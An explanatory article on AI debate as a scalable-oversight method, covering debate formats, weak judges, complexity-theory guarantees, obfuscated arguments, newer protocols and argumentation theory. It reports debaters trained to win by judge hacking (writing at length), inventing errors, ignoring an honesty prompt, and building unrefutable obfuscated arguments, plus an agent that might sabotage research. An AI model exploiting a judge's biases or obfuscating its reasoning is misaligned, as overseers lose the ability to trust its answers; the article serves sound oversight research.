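# AI debate with weak judges: adversarial and cooperative formats

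## What is debate-based oversight, and what makes a judge weak?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, and the judge decides which made the better case. The judge usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2018. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In the original design, the debaters compete in a zero-sum game. Some researchers have since proposed that the debaters should look for the answer together, which changes the judge's role.

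Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses, and training then pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. These people need not be able to do the task themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example that hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can recognise one. When a flaw in a proof or a program is too subtle for a person to notice, though, their feedback rewards whatever looks right. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect this difficulty to spread if AI systems match or exceed human abilities on a wide range of tasks, and they describe debate as a way to have a second system, as strong as the first, point out the flaws.

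In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the reward is zero-sum, so a gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

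OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the game with the question of where best to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and another, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds convincing because it is warmer. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind.

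A judge who stopped the debate after the two opening answers would have picked Bali without considering the passport. After one more statement, the same judge would have picked Alaska, unaware of the expedited passport service. A judge's feeling of being ready to decide is therefore a poor sign that the debate has gone on long enough. The exchange is also narrow because each statement only has to defeat the one before it, so nobody lists the beaches of Bali or the summer temperatures in Alaska. If Alice had answered Bali with Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural compared with human discussion, where both sides learn as they talk, but they are interested in agents at the end of training, which should already be using the best arguments available. The whole scheme depends on their claim that lying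 is harder than refuting a lie, which has some support from complexity theory.

### Helping a judge once, and training a system

Debate can help a judge answer an immediate question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic was true, showed them a debate with three short turns per side, and asked again. Success for this use means verdict accuracy, which is how often the judge ends up with the right answer, preferably compared with how often the same judge was right before the debate.

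The 2018 proposal instead uses debate for training. Over a great many debates, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards that adjust the debaters. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can give its answer without a debate. The accuracy of the trained system is then what matters.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such a training process at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human evaluators.) One copy of a model, again called Alice, writes a solution, and another copy, Bob, criticises it. A weaker model, kept unchanged throughout, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remaining fraction, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25. The two rewards add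 up to one instead of zero, which does not change the incentives. The researchers measured success by comparing Alice's final answers with an answer key that was not used to set the rewards.

The accuracy of a judge's verdicts can differ from the accuracy of the trained system. In one condition of that experiment, Bob invented errors and a deliberately weakened judge believed him, yet Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. The opposite failure is at least as worrying. A judge may do well on debates between models that have never trained against it, but badly once models have learned through training what misleads it. For this reason, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tracked whether the judge's accuracy rose along with the debaters' success at winning during training.

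Some experiments fall between the two uses. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did no training but treated each verdict as a label that a training process might later use. The judge's two kinds of mistake would then affect training differently. Rejecting a correct answer would withhold a reward the system earned, while accepting a wrong one would reinforce flawed reasoning.

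### The baselines

A debate's verdicts are hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and picks an answer without help. This shows how much the judge already knew. For questions about a text hidden from the judge, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds a second baseline, in which the judge can read the text. Debate about a hidden text should beat direct answering, and comparing it with the second baseline shows how close it comes to giving the judge full access to the text.

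Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, and in some versions the judge can ask questions. Researchers use it to represent a bad case of RLHF, where an evaluator hears only from the system being evaluated. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a more everyday counterpart, in which a person decides whether to accept what one model has just told them.

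In standard consultancy, the experimenters assign the adviser's answer, and assign the wrong one half the time. This handicaps the baseline, because a judge who always believes the adviser will be right only 50% of the time, however expert the adviser is. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it favours, so the same judge will be right as often as the adviser, for example 80% of the time if the adviser would get 80% of the questions right. A debate that beats standard consultancy may still do worse than simply trusting the stronger model, so the meaning of a result depends heavily on which version of consultancy was the baseline.

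Double consultancy is stricter. Two advisers argue for different answers, and the judge reads both cases side by side, as in a debate, but neither adviser sees the other's case or can reply to it. Arnesen and colleagues use the gap between debate and double consultancy to measure how much refutation contributes beyond hearing two sides.

Debaters may be assigned sides or choose them. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, nobody has to lie, since both agents pick their answers and may pick the same one. Most experiments assign sides instead, including the small trial in the same 2018 paper. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and agents free to choose would learn to adopt it. Assigning sides also guarantees a disagreement, but one debater must then defend an answer it may know to be false, which models trained for honesty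 may do without full effort. Some designs fall in between, such as the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues allow more choice by having a proposer offer a solution and a critic decide whether to agree.

### Three ways a judge can be weak

"Weak judge" covers at least three conditions, and a format that helps with one need not help with another.

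A judge may be weak because it lacks information. In the 2018 paper's experiment, the debaters saw a complete picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels they chose to reveal. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had read a short story and the judge knew only the passages they quoted. Debaters can repair this weakness by revealing the right evidence, provided it cannot be faked. In Irving and colleagues' limiting case, nobody ever uncovers a coin, so debating whether it shows heads or tails will not help the judge.

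A judge can also be weak because it lacks the ability to use the information it has, even when that information is complete. Elasky and colleagues tested models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. In one pairing, the debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own and the judge solved 12.5%. The judge could already see the whole puzzle and the whole proposed solution, so quoting parts of them would not have helped. It needed someone to show it a square that broke the rule, and it needed to be able to check that square. Solving and checking are different skills, so a judge's solve rate is only a rough guide to how well it will spot a wrong answer.

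Many early experiments withheld information from judges as a substitute for a lack of ability, because this was easy to arrange with the models of the time. OpenAI's post explicitly describes this substitution. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call it a poor substitute, and they have a point, because a reader who has not seen a story can still notice that an argument about it contradicts itself, while a reader who does not understand quantum chemistry often misses contradictions in an argument about that subject.

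The remaining weakness is systematic error, a tendency to err in a predictable direction. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, build them around a logical fallacy, or exploit the greater influence of information that comes early. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that also swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the result shows that such manipulation can work on people but is little evidence of how often it would appear in ordinary debates.

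Combining several votes from the same judge reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a judge favours long answers, all eight of its votes will go to the long answer. A debater in training can learn to win by exploiting such a bias, which is called judge hacking. In preliminary runs of Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, one debater, Bob, won almost every debate by writing at length until they imposed a word limit.

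Real judges combine these weaknesses. The volunteers in the study by Carro and colleagues had not studied the topics, knew less than the debaters, and in about half the cases started with a mistaken belief about the subject.

### What makes a debate adversarial

People call a debate adversarial for largely unrelated reasons. The debaters may hold opposed positions, they may have opposed rewards, so that one can gain only at the other's expense, or they may have combative manners, attacking whatever the other side says and conceding nothing. Opposed rewards and combative manners can occur separately. Two barristers can be courteous to each other although only one of them will win the case, and two friends can shout about where to have dinner although both will be happy if the restaurant is good.

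AI debate formats mix these features freely. The most cooperative one in the table, Disagreement Resolution, comes from Jiang and colleagues. Two models start with different answers and look for the crux, which is the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each round, each model may keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The table also separates formats that train models with a reward from those that rely on written instructions, or prompts.

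| Format | Positions | Rewards | Manners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 debate game | Free, may coincide | Opposed | Not prescribed |
| Assigned-side debate, prompts only | Opposed and fixed | None paid | Competitive by instruction |
| Alice and Bob on mathematics, with training | Alice free; Bob may confirm or attack | Opposed | Honest or hostile, depending on Bob's prompt |
| Proposer and critic, prompts only | Free; critic may agree | None paid; the rules let both win or both lose | Critic closer to a checker than an advocate |
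| Disagreement Resolution, prompts only | Opposed at first, free to change | None paid; instructions set a shared goal | Cooperative |

The mathematics experiment tests how far a debater's behaviour can depart from what its reward favours. Kenton and colleagues wrote two prompts for Bob. The "Honest Broker" prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered, while the other told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. His reward was 1 − *r* in both cases, so agreeing with a good solution lowered it. Early in training Bob often conceded. By the end he rarely did, and he behaved alike under both prompts, picking at ambiguities in the wording of a problem when he could find nothing better. This is one experiment on one kind of task, but the mechanism is simple, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward and Bob earned none for following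 the instruction to be honest.

A comparison between formats that rely on prompts alone can therefore show the effect of changing the models' positions or manner, but not how either format would change under a reward. Jiang and colleagues assume that their models generally follow instructions, and they acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would leave debate and Disagreement Resolution similarly vulnerable. Irving and colleagues designed the zero-sum reward for models that can't be assumed to follow instructions.

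## Why would opposed debaters help a judge who knows less than they do?

A judge who could never work out an answer may still be able to check one small claim. Irving and colleagues built their proposal on this difference. If each debater can win by exposing the other's mistakes, the debaters themselves will find the claim that the judge needs to check. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

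1. Any argument for a wrong answer contains at least one false claim.
2. An opponent of similar ability can find it.
3. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent gains by pointing it out.
4. Whoever made the claim must defend it with narrower claims, which the opponent can attack in the same way.
5. After enough rounds, the two disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.
6. A debater who expects all this does best by giving the right answer from the start.

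The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is shorthand for this chain. Irving and colleagues don't assert that it holds for all questions and judges, and they leave it to experiments to find out where it does.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the argument with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. Alice truthfully says the picture shows a cat and that a certain small rectangle is centred on its green eye. Bob, who has to claim it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Every lie forces Bob to invent more details that fit the rest of the picture, until he contradicts Alice about the colour of one pixel and she reveals it. They played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

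Holding debaters to what they have said makes it much easier for the honest one to win. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to name a digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the game.

A debater can also win by exposing one false claim, however many good points the opponent made elsewhere. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Because one flaw is enough to decide an AI debate, it can follow a single line of argument and stay short. The opposed rewards give each debater a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honest behaviour, but nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so the two could agree on a lie that neither would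 expose.

### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, rather than doubling each time the problem gets slightly bigger. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check even if it took hours to fill in. Irving and colleagues compare P to training a model on answers that people can produce themselves, and NP to training a model by having a person directly judge the answers it finds.

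In a debate, Bob can reply to Alice. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be the judge's verdict on question *q* after Alice says *x* and Bob replies *y*, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Alice has a winning case if there is some *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y* Bob could choose, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). If the number of turns can grow moderately with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, researchers believe, much more.

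Deciding who will win from a position in Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is a problem of this kind. There are far too many possible continuations to examine, but a computer going through them only has to remember one line of play at a time. A novice who can't tell whether a champion's move was good can still watch two champions play on from that position and count the score at the end. If both play perfectly, the score shows who was winning.

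According to the theorem, every PSPACE problem has a fast judging procedure under which perfect play gives the right answer. Human judgement can't be chosen to suit the problem, so Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy.

### A dispute settled by halving

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example, and a small version shows how few checks the judge has to make. There are 172 primes from 1 to 1,024, but Alice says there are 173. A judge working alone would have to test every number in the range.

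In the debate, Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range. She claims 97 primes up to 512 and 76 above it, and the judge checks that these add up to 173. Bob knows from his own count that the upper half contains only 75, so he disputes that half. Alice splits it again, claiming 38 primes from 513 to 768 and 38 from 769 to 1,024. The last figure should be 37, so Bob disputes it.

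Each round halves the disputed range, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 numbers to one. Suppose the dispute ends at 1,001, which Alice now has to call prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 143, and Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and tested one number. A range of 1,048,576 numbers would take twenty additions and one test. If Alice had given the correct total and split it correctly each time, the counts for both halves would always have been correct, and any choice by Bob would have led to a true claim about a single number.

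The same method works for other long calculations. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about one step. The method does not work when the steps involve chance, because Alice could choose a convenient outcome at every step, each plausible by itself, and arrive at a result that would almost never occur.

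### What the argument assumes

The judge has to be right about the last claim, even when it concerns something the judge does not understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. Someone who has never heard of a functor could still follow the logic. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw the opponent fails to point out. People also tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. In the theory, a judge above some threshold of competence no longer limits what debate can achieve, but nobody knows whether people are above it.

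The theorem makes even stronger assumptions about the debaters, namely that they have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Real debaters would also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Training would have to bring them close to perfect play and keep them there. Irving and colleagues describe how it might fail to do so. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

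### When truth-telling wins in a simple model

Even a judge who reasons well can reach the wrong answer if the debate is too short. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this with a model called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every fact. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing *N* facts each. They cannot usefully lie about a fact, because the judge could look it up. The judge starts with the correct probabilities, updates them after each revelation, and scores each debater by how much closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate than the opponent's.

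If the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more, the error in the worst case is as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen.

Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Suppose two debaters argue over whether a machine passes all ten of its safety checks, which it does, and each may reveal five facts. The honest debater reveals five passes, and the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. A judge who began by giving each check an even chance of passing would now put the chance of ten passes at 1 in 32. The winning answer is therefore about 3%, although the true answer is 100%.

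Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, any switch not yet revealed can change the answer. A judge who thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off stays at 50% until the last one is revealed. A judge who expects nearly all of them to be off confidently changes their answer each time a debater reveals one that is on.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, which the honest debater must spend a turn revealing. If the dishonest debater can do this often enough, the judge runs out of patience before the honest debater has made its case.

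Debate does better when each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer. Each fact then raises or lowers the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no") by a fixed amount. Each debater reveals its strongest evidence, and the judge's final error equals the difference between the evidence that the two sides left unrevealed. Correlated evidence is harder to handle, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) cites the lack of a good way to combine it as one reason existing debate protocols may not work on alignment research.

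The model also suggests testing a debate by swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If that changes who wins, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the dispute about primes, Bob could find the false half because he could count. Now suppose the question is whether a certain number is prime, when it is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. Alice says it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor.

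Bob knows that she is wrong. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. To choose the right range, Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers this large. RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. If Bob guesses, he will almost certainly guess wrong in one of the many rounds, and the debate will then end with a true claim by Alice about a range that contains no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she needed no special knowledge to make an argument that Bob could not refute.

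This is an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments with human debaters. In the example, the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, but there is no such test for an argument that a drug is safe or that a research plan will work. Telling the judge to distrust any long argument that nobody has fully checked does not help, because the judge would then also reject honest arguments that are equally long and unchecked. The second step of the refutation argument fails, since an opponent may know that an argument is false and still be unable to say where the error is.

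### Writing out the whole argument

One way opposed debaters can help a less knowledgeable judge is by making every step of the work visible. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, does the entire task and writes down each step. Her opponent, Bob, reads the transcript and names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw, because each step is small enough for Bob to check and he can go through them all.

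Doubly-efficient debate limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires, and can still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

The protocol also handles questions on which people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study, saying it has a clear methodological flaw, and estimates that three in four people would agree. If Bob objects, the researchers put that one question to a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. When the next step depends on chance, the protocol combines random numbers from both debaters so that Alice cannot choose the outcome.

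The proof depends on three main conditions. A person with enough time must be able to verify the whole written argument. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately. Small changes in those judgements must also have a limited effect on the result: if no judgement's probability changes by more than *ε*, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *Kε*, where *K* is a modest number. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K*, and even a constant number can be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol would draw on the order of 20 million human judgements to settle Bob's objection. A proof like this is meant to show that the number does not grow with the task, and its constants may be much larger than necessary.

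The judge may need to read only a tiny part of such a transcript. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Debate is efficient with your time*, one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and the other, Bob, gives the number of a step that he disputes. The judge reads that number, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For a calculation of *s* steps, this comes to at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps. The theorem extends this logarithmic growth to every problem that an efficient debate can settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, but that is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of the input. Their upper bound for a calculation of a trillion steps is 43 bits. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power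 and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without error, so it measures how little the judge has to read but does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Making the arguer bear the doubt

Writing everything out gives up the main advantage of halving, which is that nobody has to look at most of the argument. For example, a programmer defending a large software change would have to document how and why every piece works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to dividing claims into parts but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw.

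Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and divides it further. At each level, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. Alice earns a reward proportional to the gap if she predicted its direction, and Bob loses the same amount. Finally, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

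Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, he will be off by about 1 point. Alice can't gain much from Bob's uncertainty because she is just as uncertain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, provided that she can answer all of her own subclaims and that her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some fairly small number *ρ*. Take the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the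 majority, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with a hundred steps, all of which must be correct, has a *ρ* of 100. (The first version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability. Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to roughly what her correct answers should earn. But true arguments that are unstable also lose, because the protocol cannot tell them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and keeping this kind of debate for questions that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The proof's bound on how many times more contains 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. For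 ten subclaims, that part alone is about a billion, so the proof is only useful when Alice divides her claims into a few parts at a time.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) get a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems from a simpler rule. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. Eventually the judge checks one small claim.

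Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be flawed or fail to support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. If she had claimed only 50 papers, which the sensitivity rule forbids, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

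With three levels of this kind, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. About 300 debates would catch it with 99% probability, whereas checking everything would mean examining nearly a million (99³) small claims. In general, for an argument with *d* levels, the chance that a single debate catches a false answer is at least 1/*ρᵈ*.

The newer protocol's guarantee holds for each question, not just on average over many questions as in prover-estimator debate. Each side's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly whatever the other does, whereas Bob's best strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on what Alice does. Alice must still be able to answer her own subclaims and find an argument that isn't too sensitive. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer than *ρᵈ* human judgements if it treats the judge as a black box,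 which it can question but whose inner workings it can't use. This may be close to a real limit for arguments that divide claims into subclaims, because it's hard to see how anyone could read the "code" behind a person's judgement.

### When the judge's errors are systematic

These proofs all assume that the judge's verdicts on the smallest claims are correct. They show that a debate gives the same answer that this judge would reach by checking every part of the argument. If the judge has a consistent blind spot, the debate reproduces it. In the dispute about primes, a judge who firmly believed that 1,001 was prime would accept Alice's total of 173, however many times the debate was repeated.

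Buhl and colleagues run into this problem in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Their case rests on four claims: debate training has brought the agent close to its best play, an agent playing this way rarely gives wrong answers, continued training keeps wrong answers rare after deployment, and the company can tolerate the few errors that remain. The second claim depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but they worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by cognitive biases. They consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

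Random errors by the judge can still make an honest debater look dishonest. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims at random, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 300 debates, and the protocol of Li and colleagues would count that loss as catching a lie. Asking several people about each claim would remove most of this error. Doubly-efficient debate already does this by putting the question that Bob disputes to many people.

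Some protection against systematic error remains. In doubly-efficient debate, the limit on *K* protects against a small bias on every question. If *K* is 5 and people's answers are all off by at most 1 percentage point, the final probability moves by less than 5 points. The limit does not protect against a judge who is badly wrong about a few questions, a case Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open. With stable arguments, if the judge is wrong about a few of the 99 papers and neither debater can predict which, a majority of 66 will usually survive. The PSPACE and query-complexity results have no comparable margin, because a single wrong verdict at the end can reverse the outcome.

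*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) makes safety depend mostly on the full procedure that a debate is meant to shorten, rather than on the debate. That full procedure would consult a person wherever it needs human judgement, and it must be safe even though the person makes both random and systematic errors. Whether it is safe depends on how the argument divides into parts, when the procedure consults people and how those people learn to judge.

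The judge's errors are hardest to tolerate when a debater can predict them. Alice chooses how to divide her claim, so if the judge trusts any paper with enough equations, she can build her majority out of such papers. Training would push her towards this kind of judge hacking even if nobody intended it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the same effect in research done by AI agents, where the mistakes that remain after optimisation tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

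## What kind of dialogue is an AI debate?

Argumentation theory studies how people reason with one another in conversation. One of its main ideas is that a move can be fair in one kind of conversation and unfair in another. A threat to walk away is normal when two firms haggle over a price, but it gives nobody a reason to believe a claim about chemistry. The labels "adversarial" and "cooperative" sort AI debate formats into rough kinds of conversation. Argumentation theory has a finer classification, which shows more clearly what each format lets the debaters do and how much it leaves to the judge.

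### Six types of dialogue

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published the best-known classification in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). It sorts dialogues by the situation they start from, what each participant wants and what the dialogue as a whole is for. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, reprint it in a form close to this:

| Type | Starting situation | Participants' aims | Aim of the dialogue |
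|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Persuade the other side | Resolve the conflict by argument |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof, or refute one | More knowledge, and agreement |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests, but a need to cooperate | Get the best result for oneself | A deal |
| Deliberation | A need to act | Influence the outcome | A decision |
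| Information-seeking | One person lacks knowledge | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge and reveal positions |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | Hit the other side and win in the eyes of onlookers | A way of getting along, at least for now |

Participants in a dialogue can share an aim even when their individual aims conflict. In a negotiation, the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, but both want a deal. In a persuasion dialogue, each side wants the other to change its mind, and both want to settle the disagreement by argument. Walton and Macagno put the shared aim first and hold that a dialogue succeeds only if both participants accept that aim. They trace the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that mere contestants cannot both reach their goal because only one of them can win.

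Debaters in the 2018 game have no shared aim of this kind. The designers rely on the zero-sum rule to make the debaters help find the true answer, even though finding it is not their own aim.

An inquiry starts from an open question instead of a disagreement. The participants collect evidence until they can prove a proposition, disprove it or show that the evidence doesn't settle it. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton calls inquiry cooperative and persuasion highly adversarial. He says that someone trying to persuade presents only information that helps their own thesis or damages their opponent's.

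Deliberation is about what to do. In the debate over a holiday in Alaska or Bali, only the traveller deliberates, because Alice and Bob are arguing about someone else's trip. Walton observes that people who debate whether governments should legalise drugs usually have no power to do so, and he treats such debates as persuasion about an action.

Consultancy looks like a visit to an expert, which is a form of information-seeking dialogue. But if the experimenters assign the adviser an answer to defend, the adviser is persuading while appearing to inform. Macagno (2008) describes biased news reports in much the same way in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*.

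### The rules of a critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a stricter model of reasonable argument, the critical discussion, as part of a theory called pragma-dialectics. In a critical discussion, the participants try to resolve a difference of opinion on the merits. The protagonist defends a standpoint, and the antagonist questions it but does not have to hold the opposite view. In the 2018 game, each debater is the protagonist of its own answer and the antagonist of the other's. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment only has to test the proposer's solution.

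In a 1993 analysis of Dutch civil procedure, Feteris sets out the four stages of a critical discussion:

1. **Confrontation:** the participants establish what they disagree about.
2. **Opening:** they agree on rules, on starting points they both accept and on who has to defend what.
3. **Argumentation:** the protagonist defends the standpoint against the antagonist's doubts.
4. **Conclusion:** they decide whether the defence succeeded.

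The participants also follow ten rules, listed in the encyclopedia article *Pragma dialectic*. Neither side may stop the other from putting forward a standpoint or questioning one. Anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it if asked. An attack must address the standpoint that the other side actually holds. According to the list in Changing Minds' *Critical discussion*, the protagonist must withdraw the standpoint at the end of the discussion if the defence has failed, and the antagonist must withdraw the doubt if the defence has succeeded.

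AI debate enforces some of these rules well. Taking turns gives each side a chance to object, although a debater who stalls can use up the other's turns. The halving procedure makes Alice defend whatever Bob disputes. A judge with the transcript can compare what one debater said with what the other attacked. But no debater has to withdraw a defeated answer. The judge decides against it instead, and under a zero-sum reward, withdrawing it would give the opponent the win.

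Walton and Krabbe consider an argument good if it contributes to the goal of its dialogue. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, hold that a good argument obeys the rules of critical discussion on every occasion. They quote Walton and Krabbe's remark that in a contest of cleverness "an outrageous fallacy may be the best and most successful technique". Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's standard suits AI debate better, because its designers want to find the truth and a winning fallacy defeats that purpose.

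They also complain that Walton and Krabbe's types blur how people ought to argue with how they do argue. The same problem arises in classifying AI debates. The "Honest Broker" prompt in the mathematics experiment described something close to an inquiry, but Bob's reward depended on persuasion, and he ended up trying to persuade.

### Arguing in front of a judge

It is tempting to say that adversarial debate is a persuasion dialogue and cooperative debate is an inquiry. Neither description quite fits.

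In a persuasion dialogue, a participant tries to convince the other party. Walton says that to win, a participant must prove their thesis using only premises that the other party accepts. An AI debater has to convince the judge, not its opponent. This matters when the judge is weak, because an opponent as capable as the debater would reject many premises that the judge would accept. The opponent can still object, but then the judge has to decide whether the objection is any good.

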